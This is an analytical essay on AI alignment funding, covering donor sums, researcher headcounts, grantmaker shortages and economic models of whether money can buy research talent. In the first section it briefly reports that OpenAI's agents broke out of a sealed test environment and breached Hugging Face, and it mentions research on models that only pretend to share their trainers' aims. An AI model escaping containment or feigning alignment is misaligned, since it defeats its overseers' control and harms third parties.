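# Is money fungible in AI alignment research? What funding can and cannot buy, from thousands of dollars to billions

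## Who pays for alignment research, and what the field has said it lacks

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend. It is the technical core of AI safety, which also includes policy, standards and defences against misuse. Alignment researchers look for deception in models, study how models work internally, and design training methods and controls meant to keep working as models grow more capable. Companies pay for some of this work, and a small group of donors pays for much of the rest. People who call money fungible in this field mean that it can be exchanged for the other things research needs. They believe a shortage of good researchers is really a shortage of money, because enough money can hire, train or replace them. Judging that belief requires knowing how much money and how many people the field has had, and which of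 the two people in the field said was missing as both grew.

Four kinds of institution employ alignment researchers. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, fund safety teams from their own budgets. University research groups draw on public science funding and donations. Some governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Nonprofits depend most on donors. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, awarded the nonprofit Redwood Research $36.6 million, partly for work on models that only pretend to share their trainers' aims. In July 2026, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI called in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates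 models, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on site investigating.

A grantmaker finds, judges and approves such projects on a funder's behalf. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, grantmakers write calls for proposals (a single call can bring in 500 projects), read new papers to spot people worth backing, ask former colleagues about applicants, decide whether to attach conditions, and stay in touch after the money has gone out. They judge projects mostly by rules of thumb, talks with peers and the results of similar grants, with little calculation. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote that a new hire there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and might well direct $100 million.

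### How much money

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. The other established funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn funds most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors to make small grants, often to individuals. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation advise wealthy people who want to give to AI safety.

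Nobody has counted the field's funding the same way from year to year. The figures below come mostly from 80,000 Hours and Coefficient's own staff. The 2022 figure comes from a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 forum post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The 2019 count covers donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

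| Year | Sum | What it covers | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | gifts to AI safety from all donors | companies' own spending | 80,000 Hours |
| 2019 | about $40 million | gifts from donors in effective altruism | other donors, companies, governments | an earlier 80,000 Hours count |
| 2022 | over $70 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | every other funder | a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* |
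| 2025 | over $400 million | Coefficient's AI safety grants, a figure it has shared but not published | every other funder | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | about $1 billion | AI grants that Coefficient expected in May to make with Good Ventures' money | other donors, including those Coefficient advises | lukeprog |

The sums rise more than a hundredfold in nine years, and the true rise is steeper because the first row includes every donor and the last row includes only one. Every row covers AI safety as a whole, including policy work, advocacy and training programmes as well as research, and none of these sources gives a separate total for alignment.

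The 2026 figure is a plan, and Coefficient's expected total giving leaves little room for it. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected the organisation to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, TNW reported in September, with about half going to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That leaves roughly $1 billion for AI and everything else Coefficient supports, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Money set aside can also take a while to go out. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that by 30 November Coefficient had funded about $373 million of grants on GiveWell's advice that year, out of the $1 billion it had promised, even though funders have far more practice at placing large sums in global health than in AI.

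80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. It bases this on Coefficient, which had given over $6 billion to all causes, more than half of it outside AI, and had supplied well over half of all AI safety funding up to 2024. The $5 billion is more a ceiling than an estimate, and the real total is probably well below it. Coefficient's AI grants up to 2023 came to only about $300 million, and its $400 million for 2025 and half of its planned $1 billion for 2026 add $900 million. The guide's author used to work for Coefficient, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the figure comes from an insider. The press reports bigger sums, such as the $8 billion since 2014 in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, but these cover all of Coefficient's causes.

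Two much larger pools of money may follow, both made up of shares in companies whose systems alignment researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26 per cent of the company. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", the foundation's term for preparing society for the risks of AI. Part of that money is the first instalment of an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience combined. Alignment is a small part of these sums. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. AI model safety is one of the programme's four areas, alongside engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of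 AI on young people, and Zaremba does not say how the money is divided among them.

The other pool comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Transformer valued that pledge at about $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83, which made the company worth about $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledge $112 billion. Nicole Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's filing with the regulator, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

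Anthropic has gone further than its founders and put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have also pledged about $23 billion in stock. The company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion. These values depend on the share price, and the total for the fund, pledges and match fell from about $156 billion on 19 November to about $144 billion four days later. Most of the stock cannot be sold or given away yet. Many employees must wait until spring 2027 for the bulk of their shares, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs.

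How much of this will go to alignment research is unknown, but the first signs point to other causes. Bradley Olson (2026) reported in October, in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, that Anthropic intends to keep its own safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The company gifts that Canelakes lists support Bay Area charities, studies of the labour market, fellowships at nonprofits and a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. On 30 November, after the listing, Coefficient committed $3.5 billion, all of it for global health.

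Forecasts for the coming years therefore vary widely. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If they paid out a tenth each year, all causes together would receive about $37 billion annually. A twentieth of that would be nearly $1.9 billion, almost double what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026, but nobody has promised that much. A fall in AI share prices would also shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies, as TNW points out, perhaps just when more scrutiny was needed.

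### How many people

The most complete recent headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese listed the organisations he could find, estimated the staff of each, and arrived at the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so technical work, which is closer to alignment research, had doubled in three years, while non-technical work had grown fivefold.

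Several people think the count is too low. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese replied that he had not known of the ones the commenter named and would add them. His method also leaves out people who spend only part of their time on the field, such as a researcher who studies language models in general and sometimes tests a new alignment method. In May 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, extended McAleese's trend to about 1,400 full-time equivalents, technical and non-technical together. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that even this was probably an underestimate, because McAleese had undercounted lab staff and missed academics, but had no better number. The field is small by any of these counts. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the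 columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the AI companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Funding has grown much faster than headcount. Between 2022 and 2026, the largest funder's AI grants were set to rise about fourteenfold, from a little over $70 million to about $1 billion, while the number of people rose by a factor of 3.5, from 400 to Abramovitch's estimate of 1,400. The comparison is crude because the headcount includes lab employees, who aren't paid by grants. But if the 2022 count is right, the 2026 count would have to be too low by a factor of four for headcount to have grown as fast as the grants.

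### What the field has said it lacks

In the late 2010s, people in alignment usually said the field lacked talent. 80,000 Hours explained in its career advice that a field can raise money quickly but needs time to train researchers, and that people able to lead a team or mentor newcomers are even scarcer.

By 2021 and 2022 the field had a surplus of money. Grantmakers had been telling Wentworth for years that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left over. Their problem was turning that money into new researchers, through recruitment or training. Then in February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund, which set a low bar for grants and gave freely until the exchange went bankrupt that November. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post thought the fund's money, and the promise of more, had drawn many people into the field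 and led to many new projects.

In mid-2023, Wentworth wrote that alignment grantmaking had gone from short of projects to short of money within a month or two. A new funding round called Lightspeed Grants had attracted far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was supporting Wentworth, could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make. His account relied on conversations with grantmakers, which are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field. However, someone speaking for the Long-Term Future Fund and someone from FAR AI, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, each confirmed that their organisation could use money.

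Others in the same discussion blamed a shortage of staff at the funders. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy made 53 grants in AI safety in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes about as much work to assess as a large one, a funder with few staff will favour large grants to organisations it already knows. An established nonprofit might then get $1 million more easily than an unknown individual gets $10,000. Open Philanthropy's staff had told another participant that they had too few people to hand out money fast enough. But a third participant recalled that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants after FTX failed, citing a shrinking supply of money. Both accounts could be true if small applicants lacked money while the largest funder was short of staff.

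Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, served in three rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two at a time to recommend grants. He found few applicants worth backing in 2021, but more than the fund could pay for in 2024 and 2025. His experience is more telling than most such reports because the same person was judging for the same fund each time, though his standards may have shifted over four years.

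By May 2026 Coefficient Giving had money to grant but too few grantmakers to direct it. Muehlhauser wrote that when it hired one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually sat in an account for another year. His team had closed one call for proposals so that its staff could search for founders of new organisations, who were also scarce. Coefficient also set up *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to launch ambitious AI safety projects. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs when he described the shortage, and the blogger Scott Alexander disputed his account, replying that he could name five organisations ready to make good use of another $10 million.

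People in the field call it talent-constrained when one more good researcher is currently harder to find than the money to employ one, and funding-constrained when the money is harder to find. In 2023, the commenter from FAR AI compared an able person joining the laboratory with the same person taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating much of the salary. The commenter said that FAR AI would still rather hire anyone who met its standard, but that the two options had become much closer in value than before. For someone with high earning power and only a modest talent for the research, donating might well do more good.

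Whether the field seems to lack talent or money depends on when you look and how much is being spent. FTX's money first made researchers look scarce, then drew new ones into the field, but it was gone by the time they applied for grants. The answer also depends on the funder's standards. A strict funder rejects most applicants and reports a lack of talent, while a more lenient one runs out of money on the same applications. Neither description fits 2026 very well, because Coefficient could not grant its money fast enough while some nonprofits could not fund their plans.

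## Three meanings of "money is fungible", and the argument in premises

People who disagree about whether money is fungible in AI safety are often discussing different claims. Some mean that one dollar is as good as another, whoever gives it. Some mean that a gift to one organisation frees another donor's money for something else. Others mean that money can substitute for researchers. Only the third claim implies that a shortage of talent is really a shortage of money, and it can be false even if the other two are true.

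### One dollar for another

In the ordinary sense, a good is fungible when any unit of it can replace any other. Money is the usual example, since a laboratory can pay a salary from anyone's donation. But the donor sometimes matters. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports that Open Philanthropy generally paid no more than half the budget of the organisations it supported to build up effective altruism. An organisation at that limit could ask Open Philanthropy for another dollar only if it raised a matching dollar elsewhere.

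A donor's stake in an AI company can create a conflict of interest for the recipient. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and it required that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought Anthropic's own employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. An evaluator might have to turn down a gift from an Anthropic employee and accept the same amount from a foundation. Exceptions like these limit which donations an organisation can take, but they don't affect whether it can find good people to hire.

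### One donor's money for another's

Suppose Coefficient Giving will cover whatever a laboratory cannot raise elsewhere. If someone else gives the laboratory $1 million, Coefficient saves $1 million and the laboratory's budget stays the same. The donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient does with the savings. Economists have looked for this effect, called displacement, in medical research, which has far more data than alignment.

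*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all the applications that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) received for its standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. NIH reviewers score each application, and the agency funds them roughly in order of score until the money runs out. The study compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff, who are much alike, so a difference in what they publish afterwards is probably due to the grant. Comparing all winners with all losers would overstate the effect, because winners tend to be stronger scientists already. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, 7 per cent more than the 14 or so that an unsuccessful applicant would typically publish.

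They explain the small difference by saying that researchers who lose an NIH grant find the money somewhere else. If so, the difference doesn't mean the grants were wasted. When a losing applicant takes a charity's grant instead, the charity can't give that money to somebody else, who may then publish less. Jacob and Lefgren compared applicants with each other, so they would not have seen that loss.

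Another possible explanation is that applicants near the funding cutoff had little use for more money. Jacob and Lefgren had some evidence of displacement, but not enough to show that it accounted for the whole result. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of applicants in the United Kingdom, gives some support to the idea that more money made little difference. Winning an award clearly raised applicants' later research income but had no detectable effect on how much they published or how often others cited them. Displacement alone cannot explain this, because the winners had more money than comparable losers. The British comparison is weaker, though, because it relies on statistical weights to make losers resemble winners. Counting only an applicant's own papers also misses work by the students and staff whom a grant pays for.

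The NIH result is evidence against the idea that money can replace researchers if losing applicants had little use for the extra money, but it isn't evidence either way if they found other funding. It is unclear how well either explanation applies to alignment. An American medical researcher can apply to many funders, while an alignment researcher whom Coefficient turns down has few other options, so losing a grant probably does more harm. However, one donor's gift may displace another's more easily in alignment, because one large funder can adjust its gifts to what everyone else is doing.

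Donors may also change their plans because of gifts they expect others to make. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, was considering using some of his savings to give more than usual. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he reasoned that Anthropic employees with views like his might soon give billions, so his own money would do more good before theirs arrived. In his example, a charity receives $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9 per cent of its funding this year but only 1 per cent next year.

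This example illustrates diminishing returns, because the other donors give the same amounts whatever Kaufman does. If they instead filled whatever gap he left, a gift next year would add nothing to the charity's budget, and the case for giving early would be even stronger. Kaufman had seen something closer to this with 80,000 Hours, and wished he had given it more before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. He also said his plan could go wrong if Anthropic failed, its shares took a long time to reach the market, or its employees preferred other causes. Anthropic went public about seven months earlier than the median forecast he cited, but most of the stock is still locked up, so the period in which he thought small donors could do the most good has not ended.

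Kaufman expected the charities he most wanted to support to run short of capacity once the new money came, because programmes take time to expand. One donor's dollar could still replace another's, but neither would buy the missing staff.

### Money for researchers

As early as 2013, GiveWell was rejecting the idea that money can buy staff. *We can't (simply) buy capacity* describes a conversation GiveWell's staff had had many times. They would say they had too few people to investigate more charities, and someone would ask what they could do with enough money to hire more. They would reply that they already had enough money and were trying to hire.

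Money could make up for missing researchers in two ways. It could bring in more of them, which GiveWell was finding hard, or it could buy other things that let the existing ones do more. Buying other things is substitution in the economist's strict sense, and economists often describe it with this formula:

R = [a·M^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the amount of research, L is the number of skilled researchers, and M is everything else that money buys, such as computing time, equipment and support staff. The weight on M is a, which is between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ, which is below 1, determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If researchers became 1 per cent more expensive relative to everything else, a laboratory minimising its costs would raise its ratio of M to L by σ per cent. When σ is close to 0, the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like aircraft and pilots.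 When σ is very large, one input can replace the other almost perfectly.

With a = 0.5 and M = L = 1, R equals 1. If M rises tenfold and L stays the same, the new R depends on σ. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and R is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8. More money shrinks the 0.5/10 term towards zero but leaves the other at 0.5, so research can never quite double, however large M becomes. If σ = 1, then ρ = 0 and the formula would require dividing by zero, but its limit as ρ approaches zero is √(M × L), or about 3.2. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and R is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or about 4.3.

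| Increase in M, with L fixed | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for alignment research, but they show why past experience may be a poor guide to very large budgets. Doubling M raises research by between 33 and 46 per cent in all three columns, so a funder who saw a laboratory double its spending could hardly tell which column it was in. With a thousand times the money, the laboratory would produce anywhere from just under twice as much research to more than 200 times as much, depending on the column.

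If σ = 0.5 and the number of researchers doubles while M rises tenfold, R rises to 3.3, which no amount of M could achieve with the original staff. So where other inputs are a poor substitute for researchers, large sums are useful only if they also increase the number of researchers. AI systems that can do research would blur the distinction between researchers and other inputs, since a laboratory buys them like equipment but they do some of the researchers' work.

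### The argument

Most people who think money could solve the talent shortage have hiring and training in mind. Forum debates contain the argument in pieces, and put together it has three premises:

1. Supply: more money brings in more people able to do useful work.
2. Selection: funders can pick those people out as fast as the money arrives.
3. No offsetting harm: the money does not lower the value of work already under way.

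Therefore the shortage of researchers is a shortage of money.

The argument needs all three premises. Without Supply, higher pay mostly moves the same people between employers. Without Selection, higher pay also attracts people who cannot do the work, and funders, unable to tell who can, pay them too. Without the premise about harm, the field could end up worse off even if the new research is good, for example if established researchers dropped their best ideas to chase the new grants.

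Even with all three, the conclusion needs to specify a price. Some sum might persuade one more excellent researcher to join, but if it is $50 million, a funder could reasonably spend it on something else. The argument also has difficulty with a funder that already has money it cannot spend, as Coefficient reported in 2026. A defender could reply that Coefficient should use the money to hire more grantmakers, but this applies the same argument to a different job, and Coefficient would then have to find, recognise and train good grantmakers.

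### The case for paying more

*Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case most forcefully. It responds to a claim that effective altruists had $46 billion and did not know where to spend it. If too few qualified people are applying, the post argues, the movement's institutions should "increase the salaries they offer until there are" enough. The $46 billion was meant for every cause the movement supports, and much of it was the paper wealth of FTX's founders, which vanished that November. But even if the movement had less money, the question would remain why anyone with unspent money should complain about a lack of staff.

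Most of the post consists of excerpts from a debate on Scott Alexander's blog about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then known for mathematical work on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, said that MIRI had a great deal of money and was desperate for more useful research. Daniel Kirmani asked why it didn't just pay very able people very high salaries. He pointed to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. He thought the hard part was gathering the best people, and that useful work would follow.

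Others in the debate doubted that MIRI had really tried. According to its website, it was hiring less than in recent years. Would-be research fellows first had to attend a workshop, and the latest one that one participant in the debate could find was in 2018. MIRI also recommended going to several local meetings and publishing ideas on its forum before applying. Another participant remarked that people with the right skills could easily get jobs paying over $500,000 at a large technology company. A commenter, Froolow, suggested hiring a search firm, at a cost of perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 for each person it found. These criticisms are a strong reply to the claim that MIRI's experience proves money cannot buy researchers, because a hiring process that puts off most applicants will fail at almost any salary.

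One participant in the debate suggested paying $500,000 to Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and one of the world's best-known mathematicians, to spend half of each year on alignment. He would be free to do his own mathematics for the rest. Readers of the LessWrong post raised the offer to $10 million, and one said the suggestion was serious. A year later, *Recruit the World’s Best for AGI Alignment* proposed making such offers by invitation to Fields medallists, leading programmers and anyone else on a panel's list of ideal recruits. It suggested $5 million for a year's work, and as much as $1 billion in some cases.

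A funder pays for offers like these only if someone accepts, so a refusal costs little. Some readers warned, however, that an academic might take offence at what looked like a bribe, and one reported that people in universities had often refused offers above $500,000. An accepted offer of $10 million would use about 1 per cent of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026, and it would show whether a great mathematician new to the field could make progress on alignment.

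Kokotajlo was puzzled by the shortage, but he offered several reasons why paying more might not work. One was that researchers with other interests did not seem very motivated by money. He had never heard of anyone who thought AI risk was science fiction but sent MIRI a useful proof in the hope of a job. This challenges the Supply premise, but the evidence is weak, since someone outside the field might not have known that MIRI paid for such work. One participant said he would have considered applying if he had known about the six-figure salaries. Kokotajlo also argued that if money could simply buy talent, startups should never beat far richer companies, yet they sometimes do. However, startups give early employees shares that may make them rich, so money may be part of the reason they win.

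Measurement was a more serious difficulty, and it affects Selection. An employer can pay people to improve a number with little supervision. But if someone has to read each report, check its facts and discuss why it matters, every new researcher takes up time that experienced ones could spend on their own work. Kirmani proposed having many people produce research, reviewing a small random sample thoroughly and paying each person according to the quality of whatever the reviewers checked. That would reduce reviewing, but the reviewers would still need to recognise good alignment work. A related proposal, for $10 million prizes, also relied on leading alignment researchers to decide what counted as progress. Success was easier to judge for the builders of the atomic bomb, because they could draw on an established science and a test explosion would show whether the bomb worked.

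Kokotajlo also thought that a few researchers might do most of the valuable work, with the very best perhaps 100 times as productive as someone at the 95th percentile. If these rough figures are anywhere near right, the $10 million offer to Tao looks better and hiring thousands of people looks worse. L in the formula would then have to measure researchers' skill instead of their number, and one outstanding recruit might add more to it than a hundred ordinary ones.

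### What employers said a hire was worth

If money could easily bring in another good researcher, employers would not value the ones they had far above the cost of finding and paying a replacement. 80,000 Hours collected such valuations from leaders in effective altruism in 2017 and 2018, mostly at meetings in Oakland. The respondents came from organisations such as MIRI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Not all of them were discussing alignment researchers. In 2018, typical senior roles included director of research and director of operations, and junior ones included research assistant and events organiser.

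80,000 Hours asked them how much money would make up for going without a typical recent hire for three years. It published both years' answers in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

| Hire | Year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1 million | $19 million |
| Senior | 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3 million | $20 million |
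| Junior | 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Junior | 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2 million |

In another 2018 question, closer to alignment, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million, with a tenth below $350,000 and a tenth above $8.2 million. This time the person would be a permanent addition, so the amounts aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The answers also depended on what respondents thought the money would otherwise pay for. Some may have pictured Open Philanthropy cutting its other work on the long-term future that year, while others may have pictured it making slightly smaller global health grants thirty years later.

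Taken at face value, the answers count against the view that organisations only needed to pay more. If a search firm could have found another senior person of the same quality for Froolow's $100,000, an organisation would have had no reason to ask for $3 million on top of the salary it would save. Either these organisations were overlooking a much less expensive way to replace people, or a replacement was much harder to find than Froolow thought, or the answers were wrong.

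Leaders' comments in 2017 suggest that many believed a replacement was hard to find. One thought that raising salaries by 50 per cent might increase hiring by about 10 per cent. Existing staff would need a rise too, so total costs would go up by roughly 30 per cent. Each additional hire would therefore cost about three times as much as an existing employee, although the respondent also expected current staff to become slightly more productive and likelier to stay. Another leader said that more qualified people "just don't really exist". Some pointed to limits on what their institutions could pay, and one feared that higher salaries would not attract the most suitable candidates, who tended to be the most altruistic. A few wanted to raise pay or hire recruiters, and said that many good candidates probably didn't know the jobs existed.

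But the valuations are shaky. The average for senior hires in 2017 fell from $7.6 million to $3.6 million when 80,000 Hours left out a single answer. The wording also changed. In 2017 the question was about a recent hire becoming available three years later, and in 2018 it was about that person stopping work for three years. Losing someone already in the job may seem worse than waiting longer to find them, which could explain some of the rise in the medians.

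80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) advised readers not to base career decisions on the precise figures. It said mistakes had probably pushed the figures up, since most people had answered after a couple of minutes' thought. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not everything they might do with a few million dollars, and they may have forgotten that losing the colleague would free some of a manager's time. But high figures were not absurd in themselves. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee, so someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could be worth far more than their salary.

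Part of the value also came from work that the employer would have to repeat with a new recruit. Someone who has been in a job for a year has been through the search, trial period and training, and colleagues have learned how far to trust them. After a recruitment round in 2018, Open Philanthropy found that it often could not tell which candidates suited its research jobs until about two months into a trial. An organisation could therefore put a very high price on its last hire and still have good reasons not to hire again quickly.

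The cost of management can also turn small differences between candidates into large ones. In an example from 80,000 Hours, each new person takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. Someone who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The stronger candidate produces about a third more but is worth five times as much to the organisation. Candidates who look nearly as good as the successful one may therefore not be worth hiring.

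The most damaging criticism is that the answers may have reflected how little organisations valued extra donations. A charity that can raise money whenever it needs to has little use for another $1 million, so it will ask for a lot of money before it gives up an employee. The formula has the same ambiguity. With a = 0.5, the amount of M needed to replace a small loss of L is (M/L)^(1/σ) for each unit lost. This is 1 when M and L are equal. If M then rises tenfold, it becomes 100 for σ = 0.5, 10 for σ = 1 and 3.2 for σ = 2. A high price can therefore mean either that money is a poor substitute for people or that there is a lot of money available. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the same kind of organisation the same question as funding grew, and see how the price changed.

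Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* dealt with part of the problem by asking about a choice that employers face. Leaders of effective altruist organisations estimated how much more their first-choice candidate was worth than their second choice in a typical hiring round. According to the survey's summary, the average was $88,737 for a junior hire and $455,278 for a senior one. These amounts are much smaller than most of those from 2018, as one would expect when the alternative is the second-choice candidate rather than an unfilled position. They are still rough guesses from a survey of only 25 people, and they still measure value in donations to the respondent's own organisation.

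### How the sum changes the argument

Whether each premise is true depends on how much money a funder wants to spend and how quickly. Suppose a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads. Then $1 million pays for four researchers for a year. Four capable researchers may well have applied for grants and narrowly missed getting them. To spend $1 billion a year this way, a funder would need 4,000 researchers, nearly three times Abramovitch's estimate of everyone working in AI safety. Most would have to come from outside the field, and many would need training before they could contribute.

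Selection becomes harder in the same way. An experienced grantmaker can get to know four applicants well. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct $30 million in their first year. At that rate, $1 billion would take more than thirty new grantmakers. If each directed $100 million, ten would be enough, but each would have less time to examine any given million.

A gift of $1 million is also too small to do much harm, because it is a thousandth of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026. Another $1 billion would double that budget and could change which topics researchers choose, what salaries they expect and whom they are willing to criticise. Some of those changes might reduce the value of work that was already going well.

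Leaders in effective altruism expected each extra dollar to do less good as a donation grows, but still some good. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked some of them to imagine a well-informed donor who wins a lottery and has to give all the winnings away. The median guess was that $1 billion would do 4.5 times as much good as $100 million, which means the additional $900 million would do a little under 40 per cent as much good per dollar as the first $100 million. Only 20 people answered, and the donor could give to any cause, including global health, where a charity can often use more money without finding rare researchers. If the donor could give only to alignment, the additional money would probably do even less good relative to the first $100 million.

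What a funder can buy depends on how quickly it must spend its money as well as how much it has. A funder that spreads $1 billion over twenty years can train people and wait to see whose work holds up, but one that must spend it in one year has to choose mostly among people who are already available. If good applicants run out, it can lower its standards or leave some of the money unspent. Waiting protects the quality of its grants but delays the research the money could have paid for.

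## Does higher pay bring in more good researchers?

The Supply premise is about how many more capable people would do alignment research if funders spent more on it. Economists measure the response to pay with the supply elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. A 10 per cent pay rise brings in about 5 per cent more researchers if ε is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more if ε is 2.

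### What a bigger wage budget buys

Suppose the number of researchers, L, depends on their pay, w, like this:

L = k·w^ε

The constant k stands for everything besides pay that draws people to the work, such as its interest or prestige. If all researchers earn the same, the wage budget is B = w·L, so w = B/L. Putting that into the first equation gives L = k·(B/L)^ε, and multiplying both sides by L^ε gives

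L^(1+ε) = k·B^ε

The number of researchers therefore grows in proportion to B^(ε/(1+ε)), and pay in proportion to B^(1/(1+ε)). The two exponents add up to 1, so any budget growth that doesn't go to hiring more people goes to higher pay.

| ε | People, if the budget rises 10 times | Pay, if the budget rises 10 times | People, if the budget rises 100 times | Pay, if the budget rises 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
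| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 6.8 times | 2.2 times | 46 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times | 22 times | 4.6 times |

The row for 0.2 roughly matches the guess of an effective altruist leader who told 80,000 Hours in 2017 that 50 per cent higher salaries might increase hiring by 10 per cent. If hiring in alignment responded to pay in the same way, a funder who multiplied the wage budget by ten would get only about 50 per cent more people.

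Because existing staff get the rise too, the full cost of an extra researcher is w·(1 + 1/ε), which is three salaries when ε is 0.5 and one and a half when ε is 2. A funder could avoid some of this cost by negotiating privately with each recruit and leaving existing salaries alone. If it knew the lowest pay each recruit would accept, a tenfold budget would buy 3.0 times as many people at ε = 0.5, rather than 2.2 times. This is an upper limit, since people hide the lowest pay they would accept and colleagues find out what others earn.

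Raising k can be a better use of money than raising pay. If ε is 0.5 and k doubles while the budget stays the same, the number of researchers rises by 59 per cent. A funder would have to quadruple the budget to get the same increase through pay alone. If ε is 2, raising the budget by 41 per cent would have the same effect as doubling k. So the less people respond to pay, the more a funder gains by making the work attractive in other ways.

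### Where research money went in other fields

The US government paid for a large share of the country's research in the late twentieth century, and most research spending goes on salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Their wages rose significantly when the government spent more, especially in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee argued that higher pay does little to increase the supply of such people, so employers with new federal money bid against each other for the same staff.

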